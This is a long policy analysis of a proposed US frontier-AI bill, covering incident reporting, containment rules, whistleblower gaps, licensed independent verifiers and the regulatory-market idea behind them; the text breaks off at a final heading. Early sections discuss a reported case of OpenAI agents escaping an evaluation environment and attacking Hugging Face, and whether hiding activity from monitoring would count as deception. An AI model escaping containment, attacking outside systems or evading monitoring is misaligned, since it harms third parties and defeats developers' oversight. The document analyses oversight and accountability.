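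Loss of control is the best fit. The agents left the environment in which OpenAI meant to keep them and attacked a company that had not agreed to take part, which most people would call a loss of control. But the bill does not define the term, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a developer loses control only when it can no longer stop the model. On that reading, if staff could have shut the agents down at any time, the company had a serious security failure but never lost control. The broader reading is more convincing, because the ability to shut agents down is of little use to a developer that does not know what they are doing.

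The rule on deception is harder to apply. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. The OpenAI incident began in an evaluation of hacking skill, so the exclusion probably would not apply. Even so, the rule would cover the incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI, for example by hiding their activity from its monitoring. Escaping through an unnoticed software flaw might involve no deception.

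OpenAI would therefore probably have had to file a report, mainly because of the phrase "loss of control". A duty that carries penalties of $1 million a day should not depend on an undefined phrase. Congress could easily define "loss of control" to include a model acting outside the limits its developer set.

Under the July bill, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have opted in to receive incident reports and learned the basic facts of the hack much sooner. He opened an investigation in September and later served a subpoena to get more details, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports.

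The public would have gained much less. The reports are confidential, and section 4 does not require a developer to tell the victim of an attack. From 2028 the Under Secretary would give Congress and the President a yearly report on incidents, with the information anonymised and combined. Houchin wanted no secrecy about such incidents, but the bill she sponsored would let a company keep them from the public. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026) in September, a coalition complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, a problem the July bill would address only for officials.

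### Containment and the November revision

Reporting happens after the damage is done. In August, Subramanyam responded to the break-in by calling for new language on model containment in the bill and for a committee to consider the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

A framework must explain how the developer stops people from stealing or altering its model weights, but the list of required contents does not mention stopping a model from getting out of a test. The general requirements on mitigating risk might cover this, but a developer could meet them without explaining how it isolates its agents. A containment rule could require the developer to say which tests have internet access, who watches them and how quickly staff can shut them down.

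Trahan's office first published the November revision as a summary, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision widens the definition of an incident to include near misses, incidents a developer should have known about, and critical infrastructure.

Near misses would provide much more information than disasters, because there are more of them. If agents found a way out of a test and an engineer stopped them just before they reached another company's network, the cause would be worth studying even though nobody was harmed. But developers deliberately test whether models will try to escape, and if every blocked attempt counted as a near miss, the Under Secretary would receive thousands of useless reports. The final text needs to distinguish attempts that safeguards blocked as planned from escapes that failed by luck.

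The revision would require developers to report incidents they should have known about, so a company could not avoid reporting an attack by ignoring its own security alerts. Under the July bill, that company might have nothing to report until someone else noticed the attack, which would give developers an incentive not to look for incidents.

Adding critical infrastructure matters most for attacks that are serious but not catastrophic by the bill's definition. For example, a criminal might use a frontier model to shut down a city's water supply for two days, causing $80 million in damage but no deaths. The July bill probably would not require a report, because the model did what its user asked and the harm was too small.

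### The whistleblower gap

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test or misdescribed a result. ARI correctly objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation, though employees could still report critical safety incidents through the bill's confidential public channel.

An engineer who learns that someone has stolen a model's weights, and that her employer has not told the government, could use the channel because the theft is a critical safety incident. If she learned instead that the company had published false test results, that would violate the bill, but the channel is not meant for it because it is not an incident. She could still write to the Attorney General, but the bill sets up no procedure for that.

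Even in the first case, she would have little assurance that anyone would act. The Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer but only "may" review those from the public. It is reasonable to let officials be selective, since a public channel will attract many baseless complaints, but the bill could at least require them to read reports from a developer's own staff. The bill also doesn't forbid her employer to fire her. Officials would have to limit access to her report, but if only four people knew about the theft, the company could probably guess who sent it.

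The Great American AI Act draft protected employees from retaliation, but only if they reported a violation of federal law. The July bill would let employees report some dangers even if nobody had broken the law, but would never protect them from retaliation. Congress could combine the strengths of both by restoring the draft's protection, extending it to serious dangers that are lawful, and opening the confidential channel to reports of violations.

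## How would licensed verifiers assess a developer?

An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough, which the compliance audit does not decide. Section 3(c) of the House of Representatives text covers how an organisation would gain and lose a licence, and section 5 covers the assessments. Hashim and colleagues report that the November revision also relies on IVOs instead of having the government test models itself.

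### Getting a licence

An applicant would send the Under Secretary a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer took it
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and developers change
- any subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone doing the work.

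For biological weapons, a plan might describe a set of test questions, the number of trained biologists who would try to get help from the model, and how often the applicant would replace questions that had leaked onto the internet.

The bill prescribes no tests. The Under Secretary's rules would set minimum requirements for assessments, and each applicant would propose its own methods for meeting them. Fathom praises this approach because competing IVOs could keep improving their methods, while a method written into the statute would go out of date. That is a good reason to keep test methods out of the statute, but two developers with similar models could face quite different tests, and each developer would choose its own IVO.

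To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No plan could meet the second requirement if it were read literally, because an IVO can only recommend changes and a developer may refuse to make them. The Under Secretary would presumably ask instead whether the plan would uncover serious problems and lead to adequate recommendations. Congress could remove the doubt by writing that test into the bill.

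The rules would also have to provide for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks, to advise on granting and revoking licences. A panel of virologists could judge the biological part of a plan much better than a small government office. But the bill doesn't specify who would choose the panel members or require them to be independent of AI companies, and many of the best-qualified people have worked for one.

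### Losing a licence

The bill gives licences no expiry date, so the Under Secretary's main hold over an IVO would be the power to revoke its licence. Revocation would be mandatory if the Under Secretary found any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
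- Models it verified do not achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation, or did not in the past.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its obligations under section 5.

Under the rule on verified models, an IVO could lose its licence if a later assessment showed that it had approved inadequate safeguards, even if nobody had exploited the weakness.

An IVO has a defence if it can show that it identified the problem in a regular or supplemental report and recommended adequate corrective action. It must also show that the failure happened because the developer did not take that action, and not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

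Suppose an IVO warns that a model gives too much help with growing pathogens and recommends a filter to block the dangerous answers. The IVO keeps its licence if the developer never installs the filter, but has no defence if the developer installs it and it proves too weak, even though the IVO spotted the danger and the developer did everything it asked. A warning given only in a meeting would not protect the IVO either.

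This gives an IVO good reason to put its concerns in writing and recommend strong measures. An IVO could also protect itself by listing every conceivable problem in a long report, making the important ones harder to find.

Mandatory revocation may also be too blunt for a market with very few IVOs. Suppose there are two, and the one that serves three of the five largest developers makes a serious mistake. Revoking its licence would leave those three without an assessor, and the bill gives them no grace period to find another. The Under Secretary might then avoid making the finding that triggers revocation. A power to suspend an IVO from new work, or to supervise it while it corrected its methods, would be easier to use. The bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might leave room for milder steps, but it requires revocation once the Under Secretary makes one of the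 listed findings.

### What the IVO could examine

A very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted documents, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. The summary from Lori Trahan's office describes this as access "at any time", which is somewhat stronger than the bill's wording, since a developer could argue that a two-week wait was still timely.

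The bill does not mention model weights or versions of a model without its safeguards. An IVO would often need to test a version without safeguards, because a released chatbot usually refuses to discuss how to make a biological weapon. Testing only the released version reveals little about the model's underlying capabilities or what a user could extract by getting around the refusals. "Systems" probably covers these versions, but the bill would be better if it named them, so that an IVO would not have to argue the point with its client.

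The developer could impose security and confidentiality requirements, as long as they were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. For example, it could probably require the IVO to test an unreleased model on the developer's own computers, but it could not stop the IVO from interviewing the engineers who ran the safety tests.

The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so the government would learn of it. The IVO could also refer an unlawful refusal of access to the Attorney General and to state attorneys general who had opted in. These officials could seek the same daily fines as for violations of section 4 and ask a court to order access. However, an IVO might be reluctant to report a paying client.

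The access rules and other duties in section 5 also apply to risks from models that a developer uses only in-house. If a company spent six months using an unreleased model to write its code, the IVO could examine what the model was allowed to do, who monitored it and whether it had misbehaved. The quarterly summaries of internal risk do not provide this independent check.

Few organisations have experts in all of biology, cybersecurity, AI behaviour and corporate governance. An IVO could therefore subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. They would not need their own licences, but they would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment. This could help small testing groups take part without hiring the legal and administrative staff that a full assessment requires.

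### One assessment, day by day

The bill would set the deadlines below for each assessment, counted from when the developer receives the report.

| Day | What happens | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO submits its assessment report | Under Secretary and developer |
| 14 | The developer describes the corrective actions it has taken or intends to take | IVO |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate | Developer |
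| 30 | The developer submits a post-assessment report, including the IVO's opinion | Under Secretary |
| 30 | The developer releases a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment report | The public, with the redacted copy also going to the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general |

The report would describe what the IVO examined and how, any deficiencies it found and the corrective actions it recommends. A senior member of the IVO would sign it, certifying that the report is accurate, omits nothing material and comes from a qualified organisation without conflicts of interest.

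Suppose an IVO submits a report on 1 March. The IVO has found that a developer tests its model's biological knowledge only with short questions, never with a project lasting several days. It recommends a longer test with trained biologists and, until that test is done, restricting detailed virology answers to verified researchers.

By 15 March, the developer replies that it will run the test in June but will not restrict the answers. By 22 March, the IVO gives its opinion that this is inadequate, because anyone could use the model for help until June. The developer passes that opinion to the Under Secretary by 31 March and publishes the redacted report. It has met every deadline without following the most urgent recommendation. Section 5 does not require it to follow the recommendation, and the government could order it to do so only under its separate emergency powers.

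Sending the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time is a useful safeguard because it stops the developer from holding back an unfavourable report or pressing for changes before officials see it. However, the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft beforehand. Some consultation would help correct factual errors, but the final report should disclose any conclusions that changed as a result.

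The IVO sends its opinion only to the developer, which has until day 30 to pass it on to officials. In the example, officials might not learn for another nine days that the IVO considered the developer's response inadequate. The bill could easily require the IVO to send its opinion to the developer and officials at the same time, as it does for the report.

The developer's post-assessment report must summarise the IVO's determination of whether the developer followed its framework, but the bill does not explicitly require the IVO to make that determination. The mismatch is probably left over from the June draft, which gave IVOs both jobs.

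### Changes between regular reports

The IVO would have to report at least every six months, but could report more often depending on how severe the risks are and how quickly they are changing. The bill does not tie this schedule to the release of new models. A developer could receive a favourable report on 1 March and release a much more capable model on 2 March, with the next regular report not due until September.

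Supplemental reports partly fill this gap. An IVO would have seven days to submit one after determining that:

- its earlier finding that the developer's safeguards were adequate no longer holds
- the corrective actions it recommended would no longer be enough
- something the developer told the Under Secretary in a post-assessment report is no longer accurate or is materially misleading.

Suppose the developer in the example above had agreed to restrict virology answers, and the IVO discovered in May that the developer had quietly lifted the restriction. The IVO would have to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer within a week. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion on the response. The developer would have to send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving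 the supplemental report.

The seven days start only when the IVO reaches its conclusion. This is a weakness because a powerful new model might take weeks to test, and customers could be using it throughout. An IVO could ask to test the model before its release, but the developer would not have to wait for the results.

The Under Secretary could also order an assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether a developer had taken corrective action or monitor a significant change in risk. The bill mentions critical safety incidents and substantial modifications to a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the Under Secretary could have ordered an assessment of how OpenAI isolates its agents during tests.

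The bill seems to allow the Under Secretary to give such work to an IVO other than the one the developer hired. Using a second IVO would be especially valuable for checking earlier findings, since an organisation is poorly placed to find its own mistakes. The bill does not specify who would pay the second IVO.

The fastest procedure is for imminent danger. If an IVO determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary would then consider an emergency order. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this referral is the only mandatory route to the Secretary's emergency powers, and that it covers only the roughly five developers that would need an IVO. Smaller developers would report incidents to the Under Secretary, who would have no duty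 to pass the reports on to the Secretary.

### What the public would see

The developer could redact the public version of an assessment report on much the same grounds as its own documents, and also to protect personal privacy. It could remove only as much as reasonably necessary and would again have to justify what it removed. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could obtain the full report and its supporting materials on request.

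If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it after receiving a request, and could read the unredacted report in private. Journalists, researchers and ordinary citizens would have no right to request a review. The bill does not specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds a redaction too broad, although publishing an improperly redacted report would seem to violate the publication rules and expose the developer to daily fines.

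Outsiders also could not get the missing text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, because the July bill exempts the assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full report might explain how to get around a model's safeguards, but the exemption covers whole documents, including parts that would be harmless to release.

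A more serious gap is that the publication rules cover regular assessment reports but not the IVO's later opinion or its supplemental reports. In the virology example, the public could learn that the IVO had found a problem in March, but not that it considered the developer's response inadequate.

Supplemental reports matter even more. If an IVO approved a developer's safeguards in March and withdrew that approval in May, the favourable report could stay on the developer's website until the next regular report appeared. The bill should at least require the developer to announce that the IVO has withdrawn its approval, which the developer could do without revealing any technical details.

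### How soon could assessments start?

The Under Secretary would first have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Applicants would then need time to finish their plans, and the Under Secretary would need time to judge them, perhaps with advice from expert panels. The bill sets no deadline for deciding on an application. The year for hiring an IVO would begin only after the first suitable licence is issued, and the first report would presumably be due within six months of the hiring.

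The table gives three possible timetables, in months after enactment. They differ only in how long the rules and the first licence take.

| Step | Immediate licence | Three months to license | Late rules, six months to license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules issued | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| First suitable IVO licensed | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Deadline for hiring an IVO | 18 | 21 | 30 |
| First report due | 24 | 27 | 36 |

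The first timetable is unrealistic, because nobody could prepare and approve a full plan on the day the rules came out. The second is about the earliest that seems plausible. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and the Under Secretary took three months to grant the first licence, developers could wait until late March 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until September 2029. Developers could move faster, but the law would not require them to.

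Even the second timetable may be optimistic. The Under Secretary would have to propose rules and consider public comments before issuing final rules, which often takes federal agencies a year or more. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* doubts that a new office could meet the deadline. The Secretary would first have to find and vet an Under Secretary, who would then set up the office. The June draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal government pay scale, but the July bill gives the new office no such power. However, the Under Secretary would not need Senate confirmation, which could save months.

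Under the second timetable, the largest developers would have to publish their frameworks nine months before their deadline for hiring an IVO to judge those frameworks.

Some outside auditing may start without the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors would not be licensed under the FRONTIER Act, but their work could give future IVOs experience and help Congress see which kinds of access verifiers need.

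The start date also depends too heavily on the first licence. The one-year period would never begin without a licensed IVO that had room for a client. But if the Under Secretary licensed one small IVO that could serve only a single developer, the year would start for all the very large developers, and those that could not find an IVO in time could face daily fines for something beyond their control.

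The Government Accountability Office's first yearly report on the supply of IVOs is due a year after enactment. On the second timetable, that would be three months after the first licence, which is too early to learn much.

Congress could fix both problems by setting a date by which every very large developer must be assessed, and having government experts assess any developer that could not find an IVO. The experts would need money and staff, which the July bill does not provide.

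## Where did the idea come from, and what is Fathom's part in it?

The IVO is a version of an older proposal called a regulatory market, in which the government decides what regulation must achieve and companies have to buy regulation from competing private bodies that the government licenses. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, set out the model in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. She then applied it to AI with Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time. Clark now works at Anthropic, which would almost certainly need an IVO under the July bill. Fathom adapted the proposal and promoted it in the states before Obernolte and Trahan took it up in Congress.

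### Why not fixed rules or self-regulation?

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments cannot yet write rules for AI that are as exact as conventional safety rules can be. In Canada, for example, a soft toy fails a flammability test if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the fire then spreads 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Any manufacturer can run that test. A law can require a hiring model to be fair, but there are several statistical measures of fairness and no model can satisfy them all. Hadfield and Clark call this lack of usable detail the technical deficit.

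Governments often leave the details of regulation to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mainly of engineers employed by the companies that will use the standards. This works well when everyone wants the same thing. For example, a private institute wrote safety standards for riverboat boilers in 1836, which did little harm because everyone wanted to prevent explosions. But AI regulation involves choices that people disagree about, such as how much danger to accept in return for a more useful product. Hadfield and Clark think governments answerable to voters should make these choices, and they call the reliance on industry a democratic deficit.

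Standards bodies have not supplied much technical detail either. Under one international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, a company should adopt objectives such as fairness and document how it pursues them, but it decides for itself what fairness requires. The public also cannot easily check such standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 of them, under a licence that barred them from sharing the documents.

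Another problem with leaving safety to each company is that the companies are in a race, as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes. Careful testing is slow and expensive, so a company that does it may fall behind one that doesn't. Every company might prefer that all of them test carefully, but none can bring that about alone.

### What competition is meant to add

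Suppose a government wants banks that use AI to let through no more than one fraudulent payment in 100,000. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this, and every bank has to hire one. One regulator sends inspectors to read its clients' records, while another builds software that samples payments continuously. The government tracks fraud at each regulator's banks and can revoke the regulator's licence if those banks keep missing the target.

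A regulator that finds a cheaper or more accurate method should win clients, which gives investors a reason to pay for better methods. Clark and Hadfield doubted that public agencies could afford to develop them. In 2017, Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion.

They also hoped that private regulators could work across borders. One firm could hold licences in several countries and adjust its service to each country's rules, so governments would not first have to agree on a treaty. The July bill does not provide for this, although an IVO could in principle work this way.

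The private regulators in this theory could write detailed requirements for their clients and penalise violations, whereas an IVO can only report problems and recommend changes. The July bill therefore uses the market mainly to produce information and leaves enforcement to the government.

### How Fathom adapted the idea

Fathom is a San Francisco nonprofit that launched on 23 July 2024, exactly two years before the July bill was introduced. In its launch announcement, Fathom (2024) reported $25 million in funding. Co-founder Andrew Freedman is now chief executive, and co-founder Bri Treece is president. Freedman was previously chief of staff to Colorado's lieutenant governor and a partner at the Washington lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners, according to CSIS's *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman*.

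Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it refuses donations from corporations, including AI developers. Its *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* repeats this policy but doesn't name the philanthropists. The policy rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would allow a gift from someone who got rich by investing in AI.

Hadfield is a senior adviser to Fathom. In her Washington Examiner article, she wrote that she and her colleagues at Fathom had developed the IVO model a decade ago. Fathom is much younger than that, so she must mean the work that led to her book. Fathom's affiliates also include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Dean Ball, who has drafted his own federal statute.

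*How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, Freedman's essay on the origins of the proposal, starts with the history of private governance. North America once had at least 144 local times, which caused missed trains and collisions. The railway companies agreed on time zones in 1883, and the federal government did not write them into law until 35 years later. The railway example is a weak precedent for AI safety because every railway gained from using the same time as the others, while an AI developer can gain by testing less than its competitors. Hadfield and Clark similarly distinguish early standards for screw threads from the contested choices in AI.

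Freedman also cites polling in which 65 percent of voters trusted a public-private coalition to develop guardrails for AI, compared with 50 percent for the companies and 45 percent for the federal government. But that coalition included AI companies, and an IVO has to be independent of them, so the poll shows little about whether voters would trust IVOs.

Fathom's main change was to make the system voluntary. A state would license private certifiers, which Fathom called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs). A developer that earned a certificate would get what Freedman calls "legal clarity" if someone sued it for negligence. Several of Fathom's advisers had suggested starting with the law on personal injury and property damage because it exists in every state, so a standard of care adopted in one state could influence the others. Freedman hoped for a policy "that can be national,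 even if it's not federal" (quoted in *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office).

### What SB 813 offered developers

The idea was first tested in California, where Fathom sponsored SB 813, a bill that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The state's attorney general would have designated MROs to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the defendant could have defeated the claim by proving that the product was certified at the time (an affirmative defence). The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

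*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, shows how far its protection from liability went. Suppose a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family cannot recover damages from the company or the software's developer, because neither intended the death. The company would even have a reason not to look for problems, since knowing about them could make its conduct seem intentional.

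The committee also noted that Fathom hoped to become an MRO itself. Fathom had estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. It was therefore promoting a law that could have brought it business. In its statement on the July bill, Fathom did not say whether it would seek a federal licence.

Business groups and consumer advocates both opposed SB 813, for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce disliked vague terms such as "heightened care" and the exclusion of industry from the MROs. Consumer Attorneys of California objected to the legal defence. It argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards, but that a victim should not lose a case because a private certifier had set poor ones.

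McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, but the injured person could have rebutted this with evidence. The new wording covered only developers, so the car company in the example would have lost its protection. The presumption probably gave even developers little extra protection, because a person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

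By the summer of 2026 the bill had changed again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version that would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. IVOs would have assessed whether a product went well beyond the legal minimum. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other industry that uses AI. The legislature dropped the commission before passing the bill.

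Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. Newsom later issued an order to speed this up. No developer has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Consumer Attorneys of California said courts could already do something close to this.

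SB 813 at first offered certified developers near-immunity, but by the end it offered them almost no legal reward. Developers may still volunteer for verification to reassure customers or insurers, and participation in California will show whether those incentives are strong enough. If few take part, that would support making verification compulsory, at least for the most dangerous models.

### Other states

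Virginia acted before California but did less. According to VPAP's (2026) summary, the original bill would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs. The act that passed only directs a legislative commission to study whether such a system is feasible (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). A Fathom (2026) press release, which generously calls the act "landmark" legislation, reports that it passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other.

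Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot in May 2026. The state would set safety outcomes, and IVOs would check whether participating companies' products achieved them. Ohio has considered an IVO bill, HB 628. Illinois chose to require yearly compliance audits of large frontier developers without creating licensed IVOs.

None of these measures had given IVOs a track record by the time the July bill reached Congress. They show that the idea appeals to legislators of both parties, but they do not yet show that it makes AI safer.

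### From a reward for developers to a duty

Parts of SB 813 survive in the July bill. The 2025 version of SB 813 required the attorney general to judge whether an applicant's plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk", much like the July bill's test for an IVO's plan. Several of the grounds for revoking a certifier's designation also carried over.

The legal incentives are very different, however. SB 813 originally offered legal protection to developers that volunteered. The July bill would require very large developers to undergo assessment and give them no special defence in return. The IVO would instead receive broad immunity from lawsuits.

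Suppose a verifier carelessly approves a weak filter, and a terrorist then uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. Under the first version of SB 813, the victims' families could not have won a negligence case against the developer. Under the July bill, they could still sue the developer, but immunity would probably stop them from suing the verifier.

There is good reason to protect IVOs from lawsuits, because the damages from one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them, and few organisations might take the work without immunity. But the threat of a lawsuit also gives IVOs a reason to be careful. The Senate committee criticised SB 813 because a certifier that did bad work risked only losing its designation. The July bill has a similar weakness, since the main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its licence.

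Fathom also changed its position on whether participation should be compulsory. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published in June 2026 after the Great American AI Act draft, argues that it should be where the stakes are catastrophic, as with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Fathom still prefers a voluntary system for ordinary injuries and property damage. This division is sensible because a company selling a customer-service chatbot may want a certificate to attract buyers, but a developer whose model could help start a pandemic should not be able to decline an assessment.

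### Fathom's response to the July bill

Fathom welcomed the bill the day it was introduced, calling it the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. It praised the sponsors for holding both developers and verifiers to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. It also liked that the bill would not write a single testing method into law and would let the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice.

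The main improvement Fathom asked for was to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe was imminent. This is a substantial request because an IVO's recommendations are not binding.

Fathom's praise comes from an interested party. Fathom acknowledged in the same statement that it had "developed and championed" the model, and the bill would make the model's use compulsory for the first time. Its criticism is more informative than its praise because it had good reason to present the bill as a success.

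Fathom's view of competition is also less settled than the statement suggests. Freedman said in July that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would work, but in June Fathom had conceded that such a market fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the compulsory one. Fathom did not explain why. A likely reason is that a company seeking a certificate to impress customers wants a respected verifier, while one forced to buy an assessment may want an easy one.

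### Objections to regulatory markets

The Senate committee warned that SB 813 could lead to a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers lower their standards to win clients. Clark and Hadfield had anticipated this problem in their 2020 paper, which names capture and collusion as risks. They cite the credit-rating agencies' part in the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as lessons in how private oversight can fail, and medical device certification and British legal services as more encouraging examples. They argue that the government must regulate the private regulators by checking their results and designing the market to discourage collusion.

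This answer works best when the government can count the results. In the banking example, a lenient regulator's clients would soon have more fraud than other regulators' clients. Catastrophes caused by AI are rare, so a lenient IVO and a strict one might both go ten years without a catastrophe. The Under Secretary would have to judge their methods instead, which takes some of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark think governments lack. Judging a test is usually easier than inventing one, and expert panels could help, but the government would still need strong technical staff.

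In the Washington Examiner, Hadfield argues against using that staff to test the models directly, because adequate tests do not exist yet. Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they cannot say when they have tested enough to call it safe. Much of the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers. Hadfield expects a market for IVOs to bring investment and talent into this work.

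She is right that guaranteed access and steady income would help these groups, but the market may not be big enough to pay for much new science. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, IVOs would receive $100 million in total, the same amount the June draft would have given CAISI. Public research grants could also pay for better tests, and the government could share the results with every verifier, whereas competing IVOs might keep their best methods secret.

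TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to rely on established standards bodies such as ISO instead of creating new organisations. Those bodies have far more experience getting experts to agree. But standards like ISO/IEC 42001 leave the hard choices to the company, so they would not replace an IVO's judgement.

A coalition including the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity objected to giving private bodies any public authority. Hadfield and Clark would reply that the government keeps control by setting the required outcome. That reply is convincing for a target such as one fraudulent payment in 100,000, but weaker for the July bill, which requires a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model could speed up cancer research but would also add a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills thousands of people. One IVO might accept that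 risk and another might reject it without either making a technical mistake.

Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make this kind of choice. The Under Secretary could take back part of it by publishing examples of acceptable and unacceptable risks for every IVO to follow.

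## Can verifiers stay independent of the companies that pay them?

The July bill would require each very large developer to "retain" an IVO. The developer would therefore choose its own assessor and presumably pay it, although the bill doesn't mention fees. An IVO would have a reason to be lenient, because leniency could attract more business and a harsh report could drive its client away.

The small number of clients makes this worse. If about five companies need an IVO, a verifier might serve two of them for, say, $20 million a year each. Losing one would halve its income. The developer would hardly notice the fee, but it could lose far more than $20 million if a report led it to delay a major release by a month. The developer would therefore care much more about an IVO's strictness than about its price.

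The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be strict. Suppose that leniency keeps both clients, strictness loses one for good, and officials revoke the licence of any IVO they catch being lenient. If the IVO considers only the coming year's income, leniency earns it more unless the chance of getting caught is above 50 percent. If it plans far ahead and values each year's income 10 percent less than the previous year's, a yearly chance of about 9 percent is enough to deter it. The threat works only if officials can recognise a lenient assessment, which they may have to do without a catastrophe to alert them.

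Few assessors would make such a calculation deliberately. Bias is more likely to affect close decisions, such as whether a weakness is "material" or whether a test planned for June is soon enough.

### Safeguards in the July bill

The Under Secretary would have to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest. Each IVO would report its funding sources and audit its own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. The licensing and reporting procedures include other safeguards. An IVO would have to be independent to get and keep its licence, its lead assessor would certify in every report that the IVO has no conflicts, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the developer. In its yearly report, the Government Accountability Office would also recommend ways to protect IVOs' independence.

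However, the bill does not define independence from the AI industry. Read literally, the requirement would exclude any IVO that relied on developers' fees. The Under Secretary would have to decide which ties to allow, such as a former employee's shares in a developer or a consulting contract with one.

Oddly, the bill's bans on financial ties and on payment that depends on the results apply to compliance auditors but not to IVOs, whose job requires more judgement. The Under Secretary's rules could extend both bans to IVOs, but Congress could settle the matter by copying two sentences from section 4.

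Dependence on a single client would be harder to prevent. The international ethics code for accountants considers a firm's independence threatened when more than 15 percent of its fees come from one listed company. If all clients paid the same, an IVO would need at least seven clients to stay under that limit, and there may be only five potential clients in the market. The IVO could earn money elsewhere, for example by testing AI systems for banks. But if it sold other services to the developers it assessed, it would have even more reason to please them.

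The bill also lets a developer replace its IVO after a harsh report, without giving a reason. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. The former auditor then states whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for IVOs would cost little and would make it riskier to dismiss one for being strict.

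Even a fully independent IVO needs reliable records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The July bill would require developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but it would not explicitly require developers to log safety tests as they run them. An IVO might therefore have to rely on an account that the developer wrote months later.

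### No fines for a dishonest verifier

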